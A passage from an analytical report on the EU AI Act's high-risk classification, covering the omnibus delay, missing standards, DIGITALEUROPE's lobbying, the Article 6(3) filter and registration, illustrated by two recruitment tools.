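- Manufacturers that may assess their own products under sector law keep that option, provided that they follow standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements.

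The concession on delegated acts now lets the Commission lighten the duties that apply to products on the list, though it still cannot remove a product from it. The change to safety components makes Di Felice's lift example easier to judge, because the system that assigns lifts to callers is now expressly excluded while the door sensor is still covered.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records a final vote of 423 to 57 in favour of the regulation, with 174 abstentions, which the Council of the EU dates to 16 June. The governments formally adopted it on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

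Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and the product duties on 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The Commission explained in slides circulated by the Council of the EU that no AI system counts as high-risk until then. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

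### Standards and the new dates

The main reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, which Di Felice had predicted. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for them in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. None existed two years after the Act entered into force, so his prediction was right.

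When standards are missing, the Act lets the Commission issue common specifications, which give companies the same presumption of compliance as standards would. DIGITALEUROPE, however, had wanted to abolish this power because it thought such specifications would be worse than standards and discourage people from developing them. It conceded in 2025 that companies might face a heavier burden if they had neither.

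DIGITALEUROPE had more success with the timetable. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would have let it start the duties early, once it judged that standards and guidance were ready, with the new dates as the latest possible start. DIGITALEUROPE asked for fixed dates and got them. In February 2026 it also asked for a separate, faster law on the delay, so that the rest of the reform would not be rushed, but it did not get one. In 2023 it had demanded a transition of at least 48 months. The transition is now 48 months, almost to the day, for products and 40 months for Annex III.

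Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the AI Act as overregulation and calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real". That understates the change for machinery makers, who got a different set of rules. It is close to the truth for companies with an Annex III system, because the list is the same and only the date their duties begin has moved. Because the dates are fixed, the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. DIGITALEUROPE says companies need at least 12 months to put a standard into practice, so they needed the standards by the start of December 2026 to be ready for December 2027, but only one was available in October.

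## When a listed system can escape the high-risk label

A program that puts CVs into a common layout has little effect on who gets a job, while one that ranks applicants may determine whose CV the recruiter reads. Under the 2021 proposal both were high-risk if they were AI systems, because Annex III covered recruitment and the Commission allowed no exceptions. A provider could argue that its software was not AI or that its purpose was not on the list, but proving the system harmless would not have helped.

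The Council and the Parliament each added a filter to exempt some listed systems from the high-risk label, but they disagreed about what a provider had to show and whether it had to tell an authority.

### The Council's and the Parliament's filters

The governments kept the Commission's rule as the default. Their text, which the Council of the EU later set beside the Parliament's in a table for the negotiators, let a listed system escape the high-risk label only if its output was "purely accessory in respect of the relevant action or decision to be taken" and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission would have had a year from the law's entry into force to specify when an output was purely accessory.

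The word "purely" made this exemption narrow. It would probably have covered software that drafts a rejection after the recruiter has decided, but not a score that the recruiter weighs alongside an interview, even if the score counted for little.

The Parliament reversed the default, so that a listed system was high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. For critical infrastructure, a significant risk to the environment also counted. The Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported that members planned to judge significance by criteria such as the severity, duration and likelihood of the harm.

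The draft required a provider that believed its system posed no significant risk to send a reasoned notification to the national authority, or to a new AI Office if the system was meant for two or more countries. The authority then had three months to object. The draft did not forbid the provider from selling the system in the meantime, but a provider that did so faced a fine if it had misclassified the system.

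The same system could be high-risk under one filter but not the other. Software that tells supermarket staff which shelves to restock makes the decision outright, so its output is not accessory and the Council's filter does not exempt it. Under the Parliament's filter, the harm might well be too slight for the software to be high-risk.

### DIGITALEUROPE's combined test

In the October 2023 paper that lists Di Felice as a contact, DIGITALEUROPE called the Parliament's criterion superior but proposed to merge the two approaches. An Annex III system would be high-risk only if it met both of these conditions:

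- It presents a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights.
- It makes decisions autonomously, or directly informs them in a way that materially influences the decision and diminishes a person's autonomy in making it.

This "merge" is less of a compromise than the word suggests, because requiring systems to meet both conditions would have made the high-risk class smaller than under the Parliament's test alone. For example, a camera system that reads shoppers' emotions could seriously intrude on their privacy, which meets the first condition, but it would have failed the second if it didn't inform any decision about them.

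The reference to autonomy was another weak point. A provider could have argued that a recruiter who is free to ignore a ranking has lost no autonomy, even if the recruiter never reads past the first ten names.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted a similar condition for the product list, under which an AI system would be high-risk only if its output directly affected safety or materially influenced decisions about safety. But the adopted filter applies only to Annex III.

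### The case against notification

DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the idea that providers should assess their own systems but opposed the duty to notify. Starting from the impact assessment's assumption that 10 per cent of AI systems would be high-risk, it predicted that authorities might receive "hundreds of notifications per month" and warned of delays of up to 12 months.

Only the 10 per cent figure has a source, the *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2022). Axel Voss (2022), a German member of the Parliament, quotes a more cautious passage from it, in which the researchers assume that high-risk systems make up 10 per cent of total AI investments and add that "the actual proportion is unknown". The share of investment can differ from the share of systems, since one medical system may cost as much as a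 hundred office tools.

Even a reliable share of systems would not be enough to calculate the monthly number of notices. Manufacturers covered by the product list would never have had to send one, and neither would providers that accepted the high-risk label. DIGITALEUROPE also needed the number of new AI systems each year and the share of providers that would claim an exemption, but it gives neither. If every system in the 10 per cent had produced a notice, 200 notices a month would imply 24,000 new AI systems a year, which is possible in a market as large as the EU.

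Whether 200 notices a month would be too many depends on who receives them. If they were spread evenly over 27 countries, each would get seven or eight, which a modest office could handle. But companies sell a lot of business software across borders, so a large share would probably have gone to the AI Office, and DIGITALEUROPE's concern about that office's staff and funding was reasonable.

The 12 months are harder to explain, because the Parliament gave the authorities only three. DIGITALEUROPE imagined an overloaded authority that objects just to gain time for a proper assessment, but did not explain why this would take a year. Its better point, made in a footnote, was that providers might also have had to notify authorities of software updates that substantially modified a system already on the market, so a single product could have led to several notices.

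DIGITALEUROPE wanted the provider to document its assessment and show it to an authority on request, instead of submitting a notification. It pointed out that the EU's standard contracts for sending personal data abroad already work this way. But an authority can request documents only for a system it knows about.

### The compromise and its opponents

Spain, which was negotiating for the governments, had already drafted an answer to this difficulty in its compromise of 25 September 2023, three weeks before DIGITALEUROPE's paper. The provider would have to assess its own system, keep the documents, hand them over on request and register the system in a database. Authorities could carry out random checks and order the provider to correct a wrong classification. They would therefore know about the system without having to review it within three months.

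The draft was a restricted Council document, so DIGITALEUROPE may have reached the same idea independently. But the draft's date makes it hard to credit the association with replacing notification with documentation.

Spain kept the Council's default, under which listed systems are high-risk unless they qualify for an exception. According to the Council of the EU, the remaining disagreement by then was that the Parliament wanted looser criteria, to give providers more freedom in classifying their systems. Spain also proposed dropping the governments' exemption for micro and small enterprises from the entries on credit scoring and on life and health insurance. It reasoned that the effect on people's rights did not depend on the size of the company.

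More than 115 civil society organisations opposed any exception and urged the Parliament to drop the filter and restore the Commission's original wording, because companies have a profit motive to understate the risks of their own systems. At the Brussels roundtable of November 2022, defenders of a fixed list had argued that self-assessment would favour large companies.

The profit motive is a good reason for random checks and fines, but company size can be used to argue both for and against a filter. A large company can more easily pay for a legal opinion to defend a doubtful classification. But the full high-risk duties burden small companies most, so a small provider with a plainly harmless tool has the most to gain from a filter.

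The Parliament's own lawyers also objected to the filter. News reports in October 2023 described a negative legal opinion dated 13 October. Schmalenberger requested the document and describes the reply in *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (2023). The Parliament said its Legal Service had not established a formal opinion but had written an informal "non-paper" on Articles 6 and 7 and Annex III, which the Parliament then published.

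Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act* reports that the Parliament's negotiators went ahead anyway. Their revised text kept the high-risk label for systems that profile people and let authorities fine companies for misclassification, according to Hi-Network's *EU’s AI Act*. Talks on 2 and 3 October had ended without agreement on the filter, but the negotiators settled the wording of Article 6 at their next meeting, on 24 October, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023).

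### The adopted filter

The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the adopted Article 6 with its recitals. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This exception applies if the provider intends the system to do at least one of four things:

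- perform a narrow procedural task, such as turning unstructured data into structured data or finding duplicate applications;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a finished document;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it (one example is a check on whether a teacher has graded inconsistently);
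- carry out a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

Spain's September draft had three criteria, so the Parliament probably got some of the flexibility it wanted.

The adopted text and DIGITALEUROPE's proposal use the phrase "materially influencing" decisions differently. In the proposal, influence on a decision was a separate condition a system had to meet to be high-risk. Under the Act, a lack of influence is one way a system may turn out to pose no significant risk. The provider of the camera system that reads shoppers' emotions therefore cannot escape the high-risk label just by showing that nobody bases a decision on the output.

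A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act takes the term from the GDPR, where profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, health or reliability.

Article 6(4) requires a provider that relies on the exception to document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. The provider must also register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to a national authority on request, but it does not have to wait for approval. If an authority suspects a wrong classification, it can evaluate the system and order the provider to comply. A provider that misclassified its system to get around the rules faces a fine. The Commission can add, change or delete the exception's conditions by delegated act.

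### Two recruitment tools

Suppose a company sells two AI systems to recruiters. One extracts the jobs, dates and qualifications from each CV and puts them in a standard template. The other scores applicants against the job description and ranks them.

| Rule | CV formatter | Applicant ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | High-risk | High-risk |
| Council, 2022 | Probably not high-risk | High-risk |
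| Parliament, 2023 | Probably not high-risk, but the provider must notify | Almost certainly high-risk |
| DIGITALEUROPE, October 2023 | Not high-risk; the provider documents why | Probably high-risk, but open to dispute |
| Adopted Act | Not high-risk; the provider documents why and registers | High-risk |

Under the Commission's original rule, the formatter's provider would have had to complete a conformity assessment for a tool that rearranges text, which shows why the rule needed an exception. Under the adopted Act, the formatter performs a narrow procedural task, and the recital lists turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task.

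However, if the tool regularly drops foreign qualifications and the recruiter never opens the original CVs, it influences who gets an interview, and an authority could question whether the risk is insignificant. If the company adds a feature that estimates each applicant's "leadership potential", the tool is profiling people and becomes high-risk whatever else it does.

The ranker is high-risk under nearly every version, but for different reasons. The Council's filter does not exempt it, because a ranking that guides the recruiter's reading is not purely accessory. Under the Parliament's test, unfair scores could shut many people out of work, which is a significant risk to their rights. DIGITALEUROPE's test probably also makes it high-risk, but the provider could contest the second condition by arguing that the recruiter reads every application and decides freely.

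Under the adopted Act, the provider could similarly argue that the ranking is a preparatory task for the recruiter's assessment. This argument fails under the rule on profiling, because scoring applicants means evaluating them from their personal data. The European Commission gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use.

### The 2026 guidelines and the register

Many real products fall between these two, such as a tool that highlights keywords in a CV or one that sets aside applicants without a required driving licence. The Act gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples for such cases. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out on 19 May, more than three months late. The draft has separate parts on general principles, the product list and Annex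 III.

Like the guidelines on the definition of AI, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, according to their part on general principles. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) nevertheless predicts that national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it would need a file explaining its reasons. Article 6(4) already requires providers that use the filter to keep such a file, so the guidelines will mostly affect what they have to argue in it.

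The Commission extended its consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the same closing date and target. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so companies still have only a draft, though the Annex III duties do not begin until December 2027.

The AI omnibus kept the filter's conditions but changed the registration duty. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing registration for systems that use the filter. Providers would only have had to document their assessment and show it on request, as DIGITALEUROPE had proposed in 2023.

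The Parliament and the governments kept the duty to register. They called registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in a recital to the omnibus's formal text, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). But they shortened the entry. The omnibus deletes two items required by the version of the Act that the European Parliament (2024) approved in March 2024, the summary of the provider's grounds for considering the system not high-risk and the list of countries where the system was available.

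The provider must still describe the system's purpose and state which condition it relies on. A job applicant who looks up the CV formatter will be able to see that its provider says it performs a narrow procedural task, but only an authority can require the provider to explain why.
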